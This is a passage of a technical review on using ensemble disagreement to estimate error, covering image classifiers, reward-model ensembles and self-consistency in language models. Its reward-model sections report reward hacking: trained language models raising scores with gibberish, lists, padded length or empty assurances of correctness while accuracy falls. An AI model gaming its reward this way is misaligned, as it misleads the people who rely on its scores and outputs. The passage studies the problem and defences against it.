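Jiang and colleagues attributed the match to calibration. An ensemble is calibrated if, for example, the answers to which it gives a probability of 80% are right 80% of the time. In their proof, the ensemble's probability for an answer is the share of members that choose it.

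Suppose an ensemble classifies 1,000 pictures of cats or dogs, and 80% of its members vote "cat" on each one. Two members picked at random disagree on a picture with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. If the ensemble is calibrated, 800 of the pictures show cats. An average member mislabels 20% of the 800 cats and 80% of the 200 dogs, which is 160 of each. Its error rate is therefore 320 out of 1,000, or 32%, the same as the disagreement rate.

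In the group of pictures where a share q of the members votes "cat", a share q of the true labels is also "cat". A member therefore disagrees with another member at a rate of 2q(1 − q), and with the true label at the same rate. Since the two rates are equal for every q, they are equal over the whole test set.

Without calibration, the disagreement rate can differ substantially from the error rate. If only 600 of the 1,000 pictures showed cats, the average member would mislabel 120 cats and 320 dogs, an error rate of 44%. The disagreement rate would still be 32%.

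Assuming calibration also rules out the most troublesome shared errors, those that every member makes. If all the members vote "cat" on a group of pictures, calibration requires all of those pictures to show cats. An ensemble that is unanimous on 1,000 pictures and wrong on 50 of them has a 5% error rate and no disagreement, so it is not calibrated.

On new pictures from CIFAR-10, ensembles of 100 networks were close to calibrated. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot predict when this will happen. They also tested networks on a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. Networks pretrained on ImageNet disagreed with each other about as often as they erred in most combinations of training and test style. The exceptions were networks trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, and networks trained on sketches and tested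 on photographs.

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the calibration argument is circular. Checking calibration on a new test set requires labels, and anyone who has the labels can measure the error directly. The alternative is to assume that calibration carries over from familiar pictures, which they tested with an ensemble of 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They started with the pictures on which the members agreed most, and calibration got worse as they included pictures with more disagreement. This happened both on CIFAR-10 and on an altered test set that adds shrunken ImageNet pictures of the same classes. Calibration was also worse overall on the altered set. The assumption therefore fails most when disagreement is high, which is when an engineer most needs an estimate of the error.

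The results still support using disagreement as a warning sign, because error rose almost linearly as disagreement increased. Calibration does not explain this relationship, so the proof does not guarantee that it will hold on a new test set.

### Agreement-on-the-line

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to use agreement without assuming that it equals accuracy. They started from an earlier discovery by Miller and colleagues. If each of many networks is a point on a graph, with its accuracy on an ordinary test set on one axis and its accuracy on an altered one on the other, the points often lie close to a straight line:

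Φ⁻¹(altered) = a · Φ⁻¹(ordinary) + b.

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Baek and colleagues plotted the agreement rates of pairs of networks in the same way. Whenever the accuracies lay on a line, the agreement rates did too, and the two lines were nearly the same. An engineer can therefore estimate a and b from agreement rates, which require no labels for the altered pictures, and then use them to estimate accuracy on those pictures.

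For CIFAR-10 pictures with artificial fog, the agreement rates gave a = 0.870 and b = −0.239. Suppose a network is 95% accurate on ordinary pictures. Φ⁻¹(0.95) is 1.645, so the formula gives 0.870 × 1.645 − 0.239 = 1.19, which converts back to an accuracy of 88.3% on the foggy ones. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 87.4%.

The next table covers eight altered test sets. R² measures how closely the points follow a line, and 1 is a perfect fit. The last two columns give the average error, in percentage points, of a refined version of this method and of using the agreement rate as the estimated accuracy.

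| Altered test set | R², accuracy | R², agreement | Error of line method | Error of raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 (newly collected pictures) | 0.999 | 0.997 | 1.1 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10.2 (newly collected pictures) | 0.999 | 0.996 | 3.9 | 5.4 |
| ImageNetV2 (newly collected pictures) | 0.997 | 0.993 | 2.1 | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 0.995 | 0.996 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-10 with snow | 0.974 | 0.974 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
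| Satellite pictures | 0.998 | 0.995 | 1.3 | 9.0 |
| Wildlife cameras | 0.738 | 0.424 | 5.0 | 7.4 |
| Cancer tissue | 0.263 | 0.226 | 5.5 | 6.8 |

The method did poorly on the last two test sets, but an engineer without labels could have expected this from the low R² for agreement.

The line method tolerates some shared errors because it starts from a measured accuracy, which already reflects the errors that networks share on ordinary pictures. It fails if an alteration adds shared errors, so that accuracy drops but agreement does not. No theorem rules this out, and the match between the two lines seems to be peculiar to neural networks. Baek and colleagues found that for other methods, such as random forests and nearest-neighbor classifiers, the agreement line differed from the accuracy line in slope or height.

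### Large pretrained models

Baek and colleagues mostly studied networks trained for a long time on one task. Engineers now often start from a large pretrained model and adjust it lightly. In *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024), Saxena, Kim and colleagues asked whether several adjusted copies of one model still differ enough for the method to work.

One of their models was CLIP, a network pretrained on captioned pictures, which they left unchanged except for training a new final layer for each copy. When the copies differed only in the order or selection of their training pictures, they agreed about as often on altered pictures as on ordinary ones, even though their accuracy fell. Their agreement rates still lay on a straight line, so an engineer who checked only for straightness would have trusted the accuracy estimated from those rates. On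 corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, that estimate was off by an average of 37% of the true accuracy when the copies differed in picture order, and 36% when they differed in picture selection.

Starting each final layer from different random weights reduced the error to 15%. Saxena and colleagues also got good estimates for language tasks by combining fine-tuned models from the GPT, OPT and Llama families. The method was unreliable for pretrained models used without fine-tuning.

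*Shift-Reliance Alignment* (Mohammad and Younis, 2026) tested ways to choose the most accurate of 21 models without labels. The models had to say whether a given object was present in a picture. Some of the questions were misleading because the scene suggested an object that was absent, such as a remote control in a living room. The study tried nine existing measures, including agreement between models and each model's average confidence.

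On ordinary test sets, the best of the nine measures chose a model whose error was 1.5 percentage points above the best model's, compared with 4.3 points for a random choice. On OpenImages pictures, when 80% of the questions were misleading, the best measure chose a model whose error was 11.6 points above the best model's, slightly worse than a random choice at 11.1. On two other collections with the same share of misleading questions, the best measure still beat a random choice, though in one of them nearly all the models answered the misleading questions correctly. Outside OpenImages, agreement and a related measure based on majority votes ranked the models better than most of the confidence measures did.

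When at least 27 of 30 models contradicted a label, Mohammad and Younis had a different model, Claude Opus 5.5, check the item, and they removed the 835 items it flagged. Presumably, the models sometimes agreed against a label because the label was wrong.

### Networks that learn the same shortcut

A classifier that identifies a remote control by the living room around it is relying on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not everywhere else. Neural networks are prone to shortcuts because training tends to favor the simplest feature that fits the data. Networks of the same kind trained on the same pictures may therefore all learn the same shortcut.

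Suppose that 95% of the cows in a picture collection stand on grass and 95% of the camels stand on sand, and that five networks all judge by the background. The networks are unanimous and 95% accurate on new pictures from the same collection. If someone reverses the backgrounds, the networks are still unanimous but only 5% accurate. Disagreement is zero in both cases, so neither the disagreement rate nor the agreement line shows the drop in accuracy.

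Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025), in *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, trained ensembles of three small networks to sort handwritten digits into three classes, 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9. They added a shortcut to 50%, 95% or 100% of the 10,000 training pictures by coloring them red, green or blue according to their class. In one version, they colored the whole picture, and in another, only one pixel in the top left corner. They then showed the ensembles black-and-white 0s, which belong to none of the three classes, so every possible answer was wrong.

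When every training picture was fully colored, the members disagreed almost completely about the 0s. Each was nearly certain of its answer, but they usually chose different classes, and the mutual information was close to 1.58 bits, the maximum for three classes. These results cover only the 20% of pictures on which the ensemble was least confident, and selecting them this way favors disagreement. Ensembles trained without a shortcut varied widely in how much their members disagreed on the 20% of pictures on which each ensemble was least confident, but the disagreement was rarely complete.

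The networks probably disagreed strongly because they relied on color and the 0s had none, so each network's answer depended on its random initialization.

A single colored pixel in every training picture also caused disagreement at first, though less than full color did. But as training continued, the members increasingly agreed on answers that were still wrong. When only half of the training pictures had the pixel, disagreement was similar to that without a shortcut.

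The researchers also tested the ensembles on black-and-white pictures of the digits 1 to 9, to see how much they had learned about shape:

| Share of training pictures with the cue | Accuracy, full color | Accuracy, one pixel |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 97% |
| 50% | 95% | 87% |
| 95% | 67% | 67% |
| 100% | 41% | 68% |

Guessing would give an accuracy of about 33%. The ensemble trained entirely on colored pictures had learned the least about the shapes of digits, yet its disagreement was the clearest sign that the 0s were unfamiliar. The ensemble without a shortcut was the most accurate, but its disagreement was a weaker sign, although 0s were just as new to it. So the amount of disagreement depended on which features the networks had learned as well as on how unfamiliar the pictures were.

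Wimmer and colleagues removed the shortcut, but reversing it could be more dangerous. If a 1 appears in blue, the color of the class 7–9, networks that all rely on color will confidently give the same wrong answer. Removing a shortcut can have the same effect if the networks share a default answer for pictures without it. Wimmer and colleagues acknowledge that an ensemble's members may all adopt one shortcut and then show no conflict.

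Engineers can look for such a shortcut by reversing it on purpose. Mohammad and Younis erased objects from 100 labeled photographs, left the surroundings intact, and asked each model whether the erased object was there. They subtracted the model's error on questions about unrelated absent objects in the same edited pictures. The difference measures how far the surroundings mislead the model, which they call its reliance. They then estimated its error on a new test set as

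ordinary error + reliance × share of misleading questions.

For example, if 80% of the questions are misleading, a model with an ordinary error of 5% and a reliance of 0.30 has an estimated error of 29%. A model with an ordinary error of 8% and a reliance of 0.05 has an estimated error of 12%, so it is the better choice there. On new pictures from two collections, the model with the lowest estimated error had an actual error of 18.8%, against 30.4% for the model with the lowest ordinary error. The method did not help on a third collection. Engineers also need to know which shortcut to reverse, and need between 650 and 1,200 labeled examples to estimate how often it misleads.

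### Training members to differ

Another reply is to prevent the members from all learning the same shortcut. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, give a network several final layers, or heads, each with its own answer. All the heads must fit the labeled training pictures. Training also uses unlabeled pictures from the new setting and penalizes the heads if their answers there are too closely related. For two heads with answers A and B, the penalty is their mutual information,

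I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log₂ [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))],

where p(a, b) is the share of unlabeled pictures for which the first head answers a and the second answers b. Unlike the mutual information used to measure an ensemble's disagreement, this quantity is high when the heads always agree.

Suppose the training pictures show cows only on grass and camels only on sand, while the unlabeled pictures show both animals equally often on both backgrounds. Two heads that classify by background always agree, and their mutual information is one bit. If one head classifies by background and the other by the animal's shape, all four combinations of answers are equally common and the mutual information is zero. The penalty on mutual information therefore pushes one head to learn shape.

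The two heads then disagree on half of the unlabeled pictures, so someone has to choose between them. Lee, Yao and Finn choose by using a few labels from the new setting or by inspecting which parts of a picture each head relies on. In the example, one labeled picture of a cow on sand is enough. They found heads that used the intended feature in image and text tasks where the training labels did not distinguish it from a shortcut.

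The method needs unlabeled pictures in which some animals appear against a different background than usual. If all the cows stand on grass and all the camels on sand, a head that judges by shape always agrees with one that judges by background, so the penalty for agreement does not push either head to learn shape. A head can also avoid the penalty by learning a second shortcut, such as picture brightness. As with Kirsch's masks, the amount of disagreement depends partly on how strongly training rewards it.

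### Checking the spread against labels

Jiang and colleagues need only the ensemble's combined probabilities to be calibrated. *Can we trust our models?* proposes a stricter test, called epistemic calibration, for questions with two answers. The test puts pictures in the same group if each member gave them similar predictions. The labels are used to calculate r, the share of pictures in a group for which the correct answer is "yes". In every group, the average squared distance between the members' predictions and r should equal the variance of those predictions.

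Suppose two members give "yes" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, which have a variance of 0.04. If r is 0.7, each member is off by 0.2 and the average squared error is also 0.04, so the group passes. Now suppose every member gives 0.98 and r is still 0.7. The variance is zero but the squared error is 0.078, so the group fails. With labels, the test can detect an error that all members share.

The test requires labels. In any group of pictures where each member gives every picture the same prediction, the squared error minus the variance equals (r − m)², where m is the members' average prediction and r is the frequency of the predicted class according to the labels. The test is stricter than ordinary calibration because pictures with the same average prediction but a different spread form separate groups, and each group has to pass.

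The main experiments used simulated points, handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. Each picture task was a yes-or-no question, such as whether a photograph belongs to a particular class. On CIFAR-10, two methods that randomly switch off parts of a network did well, and random forests did worse than the other ensembles. These tests did not include altered pictures, so passing them does not show that an ensemble would pass on altered ones.

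An ensemble can also pass while making shared errors. Suppose every member gives each of 1,000 pictures a 0.98 probability of showing a 2. If 980 are 2s and 20 are boots, r is exactly 0.98 and the ensemble passes, even though its members agree on the wrong answer for all 20 boots.

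## Reward models that share the same mistakes

In the image tests, the pictures stayed the same whatever the classifiers answered. Developers of language models use ensembles in a harder setting, where the ensemble's scores influence which answers it scores next.

These scores come from reward models, networks that rate a language model's answers. To train one, developers show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They usually assume that if the answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), a person prefers A with probability

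P = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

A lead of 1 point corresponds to a 73% chance that a person prefers A, and a lead of 3 points to 95%. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the collected comparisons as well as possible.

There are two common ways to use the scores. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers and the user gets the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning instead changes the language model itself so as to maximize

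average score − λ · KL(new model, original model).

The second term is a penalty that grows as the new model's answers drift away from the original's, and λ sets its strength.

Both methods favor high scores whether or not the answers deserve them. Researchers call it reward hacking when a language model raises its score by exploiting errors in the reward model. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) mentions an extreme case from earlier work, in which the language model produced gibberish that received a high score.

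### Combining the scores of several models

An ensemble seems a natural defense, because an answer that fools one reward model may not fool the others. If M models give an answer the scores r₁ to r_M, an engineer can combine them in several ways:

- the mean, r̄ = (1/M) Σ rₘ
- the minimum, min rₘ
- the mean minus a multiple of the spread, r̄ − k·s, where s² = (1/M) Σ (rₘ − r̄)².

The last two methods lower an answer's score when the models disagree about it. Taking the minimum also requires the models' scores to share a zero point. Human comparisons don't supply one because they constrain only the differences between a model's scores, and adding 10 to every score leaves those differences unchanged. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) solved this by training each model to give the two answers in a pair scores that sum to nearly zero.

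In the following example with assumed scores, five models rate three answers to one prompt, and k is 1.

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 1.00 | 0.8 | 0.86 |
| Off-topic | 5.0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 1.20 | 0.1 | −0.70 |
| Long and empty | 1.4, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.6 | 1.50 | 1.4 | 1.44 |

Only one model overrates the off-topic answer. This raises its mean score above the correct answer's, but the other two formulas rank it last. All five models overrate the long, empty answer, so it beats the correct one under every formula. Raising the disagreement penalty to k = 5 increases the long answer's lead from 0.58 to 0.89, because the models agree more closely about it than about the correct answer.

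Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that no formula using only the models' scores can distinguish answers that really are better from answers that all the models overrate by the same amount. The overrated answers get the same scores they would get if they really were that much better.

### How optimization selects shared errors

Suppose a language model gives the short, correct answer 10% of the time and the long, empty one 0.1% of the time, and all five reward models score both of these highly and its other answers near zero. If an engineer samples answers at random and trusts those that all five models score highly, about 1% of the trusted answers are empty.

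Best-of-n selection by mean score returns the long, empty answer whenever it is among the n candidates, which happens 6% of the time with 64 candidates and 63% of the time with 1,000.

Reinforcement learning has a similar effect. The language model that maximizes the objective above gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability times exp(score/λ). At λ = 0.1, the long answer's lead of 0.5 multiplies the ratio of its probability to the correct answer's by e⁵, or about 148. The long answer then makes up about 60% of all answers, and at λ = 0.05 it makes up more than 99%. Scoring answers by the mean minus the spread at λ = 0.1 raises the long answer's share from 60% to 76%.

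Training made the wrong answer more common, so wrong answers now make up at least 60% of the answers that all the reward models rate highly, up from 1%. The reward models have not changed, and they agree about the long answer as closely as before.

A penalty for disagreement removes answers that only some of the models overrate, so the overrated answers that remain are mostly those that all of them overrate.

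Afrin and Shihab also derived a limit on how far the selected answer's score can exceed its true quality. They split each model's error into a part that all models share, with variance V, and an independent part with variance U. The error of the mean score then has variance

v = V + U/M,

while disagreement depends only on U. For the best of n candidates, the expected overestimate is at most √(2v ln n), apart from errors that affect all answers to a prompt equally. This assumes that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution. If V and U are both 1 and n is 64, the limit is 4.1 points for a single model and 3.2 for five. Even with unlimited models it falls only to 2.9.

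### Several copies of one pretrained model

Gleave and Irving tested whether reward models disagree where they are wrong. They started with a language model pretrained to predict the next word in web text. Each member of their ensemble was a copy of this model with a new, randomly initialized final layer that output a score, so the members began with identical weights in every other layer. They fine-tuned every layer of each copy on a different random half of a set of human comparisons of summaries.

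The researchers first used disagreement to choose which comparisons to collect. Choosing 4,096 comparisons this way from a pool of about 93,000 did not produce a significantly better reward model than choosing them at random.

One possible reason was that all the comparisons were about equally informative, so the researchers also measured how well disagreement tracked error. They trained a separate model on all the comparisons and treated its predictions as the truth. The rank correlation between an ensemble's disagreement and its error rose from 0.25 with three members to 0.36 with 42. At best, disagreement accounted for about 13% of the variation in error. The test could not detect errors that the ensembles shared with the separate model.

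The ensemble's combined predictions were nevertheless well calibrated, so the weakness was specific to the disagreement.

Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble's members were too similar because they came from the same pretrained model. Fine-tuning needs relatively few comparisons because it reuses what the pretrained model has learned, but members that stay close to that model also stay close to one another. They suggested pretraining several smaller models instead of one large one, but did not test this.

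### Separate pretraining

Eisenstein and colleagues tested this by pretraining five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion weights. The five models at each size differed only in their random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of text. They fine-tuned each one five times for each task, producing 25 reward models per size and task.

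The 25 models were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons. At the largest size, their accuracy on summaries of Reddit posts averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 summaries, they chose different ones more than half the time. Models also gave a selected answer higher scores if they shared pretraining with the model that selected it. Models from one pretraining run therefore tended to give high scores to one another's errors.

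The researchers then built ensembles of five. In best-of-n selection, a larger reward model compared the chosen summaries with ordinary ones from the same language model:

| Reward model used for selection | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% |
| Five models, same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five models, separate pretraining | 90.0% |

These figures are for the largest size and the mean score. The choice of formula made little difference, and the mean was usually the best or close to it.

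The larger reward model had learned from the same human comparisons as the ensembles, so it might have shared their errors. As a check, PaLM 2, a general language model, also judged the answers. Its judgments also favored ensembles over single models, but they showed more reward hacking after reinforcement learning.

Some flaws survived in every ensemble. About 8% of the answers that people had compared contained a list, whether preferred or rejected. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble of separately pretrained reward models, about half of the answers contained one. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied more of the original text. When the reward was for factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

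Eisenstein and colleagues attribute this to extrapolation. People slightly preferred longer summaries, and every reward model extended that preference to lengths far beyond those in the comparisons. The fitted lines similarly all continued in the same wrong direction beyond the data. Extrapolation does not explain the lists, because people showed no preference for them in the comparisons.

Disagreement did reveal some of the reward hacking. As reinforcement learning continued, the reward models' rankings of the new answers diverged, especially between models with different pretraining. But the lists and the changes in length were flaws that all the members rewarded.

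### Results with newer models

The models in both studies are small and old by current standards. *RewardUQ*, published in February 2026, used models with up to 32 billion weights to compare four ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty. Two were ensembles, one of small networks on top of a frozen language model and the other of small trainable additions throughout it. The third switched off units at random, and the fourth applied a Bayesian calculation to the final layer. *RewardUQ* counted a judgment as confident if the ranges of plausible scores for the two answers did not overlap.

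No method was consistently best. The size of the starting model and its earlier training mattered most, and methods that left the language model frozen did much better if it had already been fine-tuned to judge answers. The benefit of larger models tapered off, which the study attributes to their greater overconfidence. The study did not include reinforcement learning, so it does not show how well the methods work on answers selected for their high scores.

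In some current systems, ensemble members share even more than they did in Gleave and Irving's work. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a method for choosing which comparisons to collect, trains a set of small networks on top of one frozen language model. The frozen model represents each answer as a list of numbers, and every network receives the same list. If a thorough answer and an empty one have identical lists, no network can score them differently.

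Reward models can also share value biases from pretraining. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They used each model to score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In an earlier comparison of two models that the same developer had trained on the same human preference data, the Gemma-based model scored variations of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based model scored variations of "Freedom" highest.

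Of the ten reward models, those based on Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, and those based on Gemma to words about relationships. The language models they were built from already had the same leanings. Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models and found that the difference was surprisingly durable as they added comparisons. The members of an ensemble built only on Gemma could therefore agree on "Love" because of Gemma's pretraining. Adding members based on Llama would expose the leaning, but would not show which answer people prefer.

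But combining models from different developers does not remove every shared weakness. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a small language model to solve school mathematics problems without using the correct answers. The reward was the probability that an evaluator language model would output "Yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. When the model evaluated its own solutions, accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%. When training continued much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions became full of empty assurances that the answer had to be correct, or repeated the answer many times.

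They then averaged the judgments of four evaluators: the model itself and three models from other developers. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy again improved and then fell, and most of the evaluators accepted the same formulaic, incorrect solutions. Outside information did help. Including the correct answer in the evaluator's prompt for 10% of the problems kept accuracy stable, and including it for 1% was almost as effective.

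Afrin and Shihab estimated that the four reward models they tested reduced the error of the mean score about as much as 1.5 independent models would. If more models were added with the same correlation, the ensemble would never reduce the error more than about 1.8 independent models would, however many it included.

Another experiment used five reward models to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. At least one answer was correct for 44 of the problems. Choosing by mean score found a correct answer for 12 problems. Choosing by minimum score and penalizing disagreement each found one for 13, a difference that chance could easily explain. A single model, chosen in advance as the best, picked a correct answer for nine. The answers came from a very weak language model, so the exact numbers may not hold for stronger ones.

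Theory also supports averaging. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the closer a reward model is to the true reward on the original language model's answers, the better the gains from training carry over to true quality. The paper uses this result to explain why ensembles mitigate reward hacking. Averaging brings the scores closer to the true reward to the extent that the members' errors cancel out, so the result is consistent with both the gains and the remaining flaws that Eisenstein and colleagues found.

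Other recent methods rely less on disagreement. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers an answer's score if the answer is unlike those the language model typically gives. This could catch a strange answer that all the reward models overrate, but it could also penalize an unusually good one. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) calibrates a reward model's uncertainty with conformal prediction, which uses errors on held-out labeled examples to set the width of the range around a prediction. The paper reports less reward hacking on three datasets. Because the examples are labeled, this method can detect errors that reward models share on them. However, its usual guarantee requires new answers to resemble those examples, and reinforcement learning changes the answers.

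### Doubt about what the training aims at

Reward models can also agree on a bad answer because they have accurately learned the raters' preference for it. Gleave and Irving recount that an earlier project collected 60,000 comparisons of summaries and ended up with a language model that copied the opening sentences of each article. The project's researchers blamed time pressure on the raters, who had preferred copied sentences as a quick way to make sure that a summary was accurate.

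An ensemble trained on those comparisons could agree that copying is good, and it would be right about what the raters preferred. More comparisons from the same raters would only strengthen the agreement. Disagreement measures how much the results vary when someone repeats the training procedure. It doesn't measure uncertainty about whether the procedure trains for the right goal.

This doubt resembles the uncertainty in a conversation about what the other person means. The developers use the data and the network's design to convey what they want, and a well-designed system would have to consider that it may have misunderstood them. The doubt does not fit the usual division of uncertainty, because it does not come from randomness in the raters' choices and would remain even if the system learned to predict those choices perfectly.

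It is unclear how to calculate this kind of uncertainty. Developers could represent part of it by training some ensemble members on comparisons from hurried raters and others on comparisons from careful ones. Disagreement between the two groups would show that the choice of raters matters, but the developers would still have to decide which raters to follow.

### A robot that checks whether any objective fits

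A learner can at least check whether any objective it considers explains a person's behavior, much as residuals show whether a line fits the data. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) built such a check into a robot arm that learns from people who move it by hand.

The robot describes each movement x by a list of features Φ(x), such as its speed and its distance from a table or a laptop. A candidate objective θ gives each feature a weight, and the cost of a movement is the weighted sum θ·Φ(x). The robot assumes that people tend to choose movements with a low cost:

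P(x | θ, β) ∝ exp(−β θ·Φ(x)).

If β is zero, the person moves the arm at random. The larger β is, the more consistently the person chooses movements that suit the objective. Most methods fix β in advance, so every movement counts as evidence for one objective over another, just as each coin toss counted as evidence for 40% or 60%, even if the person cares about something not on the list.

Bobu and colleagues had the robot estimate β together with θ. When no objective explains the person's movement, β is low for every objective, and the movement barely changes the objectives' probabilities. In a test, 12 people demonstrated how to move a cup while keeping it away from a laptop, which the robot had a feature for. For ten of them, the robot identified the right objective with a high β. When people instead kept the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, the probability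 stayed spread over all the objectives at the lowest values of β.

People can also correct the robot by pushing the arm while it moves. The full calculation is too slow for this, so the robot uses a shortcut. It compares the actual push u with the smallest push u* that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

β̂ = k / (2w(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)).

k is the number of joints in the arm, and w is the weight given to the person's effort. Suppose k = 7 and w = 1. If someone pushes the arm almost straight toward the table, ‖u‖² might be 10 and ‖u*‖² might be 9, so β̂ is 3.5. If most of the push goes sideways, ‖u*‖² might be only 1, and β̂ falls to 0.39. The wasted effort suggests the person wanted to change something other than the distance to the table.

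The robot uses earlier pushes for which the researchers knew the person's goal to convert β̂ into a probability that its features explain the correction. The higher this probability, the more the robot learns from the correction. At a probability of one, it changes the weights as much as a standard method would, and at zero it leaves them unchanged.

Bobu and colleagues compared this with a fixed β in a study with 12 participants. In two tasks the robot carried a cup too high above the table, and in two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each problem, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. The researchers measured how far the features of the robot's final behavior were from those of the intended behavior.

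When the robot had the feature, the two methods did equally well. When it lacked the feature, the robot that estimated β came significantly closer to the intended behavior (p = 0.001). Participants also reported that it learned fewer things they had not meant to teach. The robot still could not learn to hold the cup upright without a feature for the cup's angle, but it avoided learning something false about the distance to the table.

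The check can fail when a missing feature is correlated with a known one. In another test, some people who moved the cup away from their bodies also happened to move it away from the laptop, and the robot became confident that they cared about the laptop. The check also cannot distinguish wrong objectives from clumsy movements by the person.

Bobu and colleagues say the biggest limitation is that a flexible set of objectives may contain a wrong one that explains the data well. This matters especially for reward models, which have far more adjustable weights than the robot's three. A large and varied dataset makes it less likely that a wrong objective will fit by chance. But it would not reveal the problem with the hurried raters. Their choices fit a preference for copying, so a learner that considered this objective could give it a high β.

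## Language models that give the same wrong answer

Reward models score another model's answers. The models that write those answers can also form an ensemble, and people often treat agreement among them as a sign that the answer is right.

A user can build an ensemble from a single language model by asking it the same question many times, since language models choose their words partly at random and may answer differently each time. The user can also build one from several models, perhaps one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, by asking each one the question once.

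Many samples from one model are an ensemble only in a loose sense, because they all come from the same weights. Drawing more samples only gives a more precise estimate of how often that model gives each answer. In the entropy formula, their spread corresponds to the uncertainty of one member, not to disagreement between members.

Several different language models are closer to the earlier ensembles. Their hypothesis class is roughly every model that current training methods could produce from the available text. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, go through similar further training and learn to answer in similar ways. But nobody can write down this class or calculate its best member, and companies do not draw their models at random from a posterior. A language model can also write any answer, whereas the digit classifiers had no way to answer "boot". The closest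 parallel is the ensemble that smoothed over the oscillating curve, whose members could have represented the curve but did not learn it.

The question may also be incomplete. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-Language Model Agents* that people who talk to a chatbot often leave out information or have not yet made clear what they want. In that case there may be no single right answer.

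### Ten samples from one model

The most common way to use many samples is self-consistency. The model works through a question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and the user takes the most frequent final answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that this raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, an older Google model, on school mathematics problems from 56.5% with a single answer to 74.4% with the most frequent of 40 answers.

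The vote can be right even when most samples are wrong. Suppose 30% of samples give the right answer and the other 70% are split evenly among ten wrong answers. Among 40 samples, the right answer gets 12 votes on average and each wrong answer gets 2.8. But suppose 40% of samples give the same wrong answer and the remaining 30% are scattered among other wrong answers. A single sample is still right 30% of the time, but a vote among 40 is right only about 22% of the time, and a vote among 400 is right less than 1% of the time.

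*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) compares a vote among 64 samples with a single sample on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. According to Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, the vote was less accurate on 56.6% of the questions for one model and 65.7% for another. A vote can still raise overall accuracy if it gains more on the remaining questions than it loses on these.

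Counting votes is harder when the answers are sentences, because two sentences can mean the same thing in different words. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) therefore measured how much the meaning varies. They sampled ten answers to each question and put two answers in the same group if another language model judged that each implied the other, given the question. The semantic entropy is the entropy of these groups, calculated with the same formula as for a classifier's answers. The probability P(c) of group c comes from the probabilities that the answering model gave to the answers in the group or, if these are not available, from the group's share of the ten answers.

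Suppose a bridge opened in 1937, but when the model is asked ten times when it opened, it always gives the year construction started, 1933. The wording varies ("1933", "It opened in 1933", "The bridge opened to traffic in 1933"), but all ten answers give the same year, so they go into one group. P(c) is therefore 1, and the semantic entropy is −1 × log₂ 1 = 0. Ten correct answers would also have an entropy of zero. If six answers gave 1933, three gave 1937 and one gave 1938, the entropy would be 1.30 bits, and the user would have some warning.

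Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of models and tasks. A wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a right one in 79% of random pairs (an AUROC of 0.790). Entropy calculated from the exact wording, without grouping answers by meaning, had an AUROC of 0.691.

The method detects what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They say it does not cover systematic failures of reasoning, false statements that training has rewarded, or errors that a model repeats because its training data contained a common misconception. Their tests included some of these errors, so they regard 0.790 as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations.

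### Errors that repeat in every sample

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if the model's preferred answer is wrong and 15 random samples all have the same meaning as that answer. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 billion to 72 billion weights, on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

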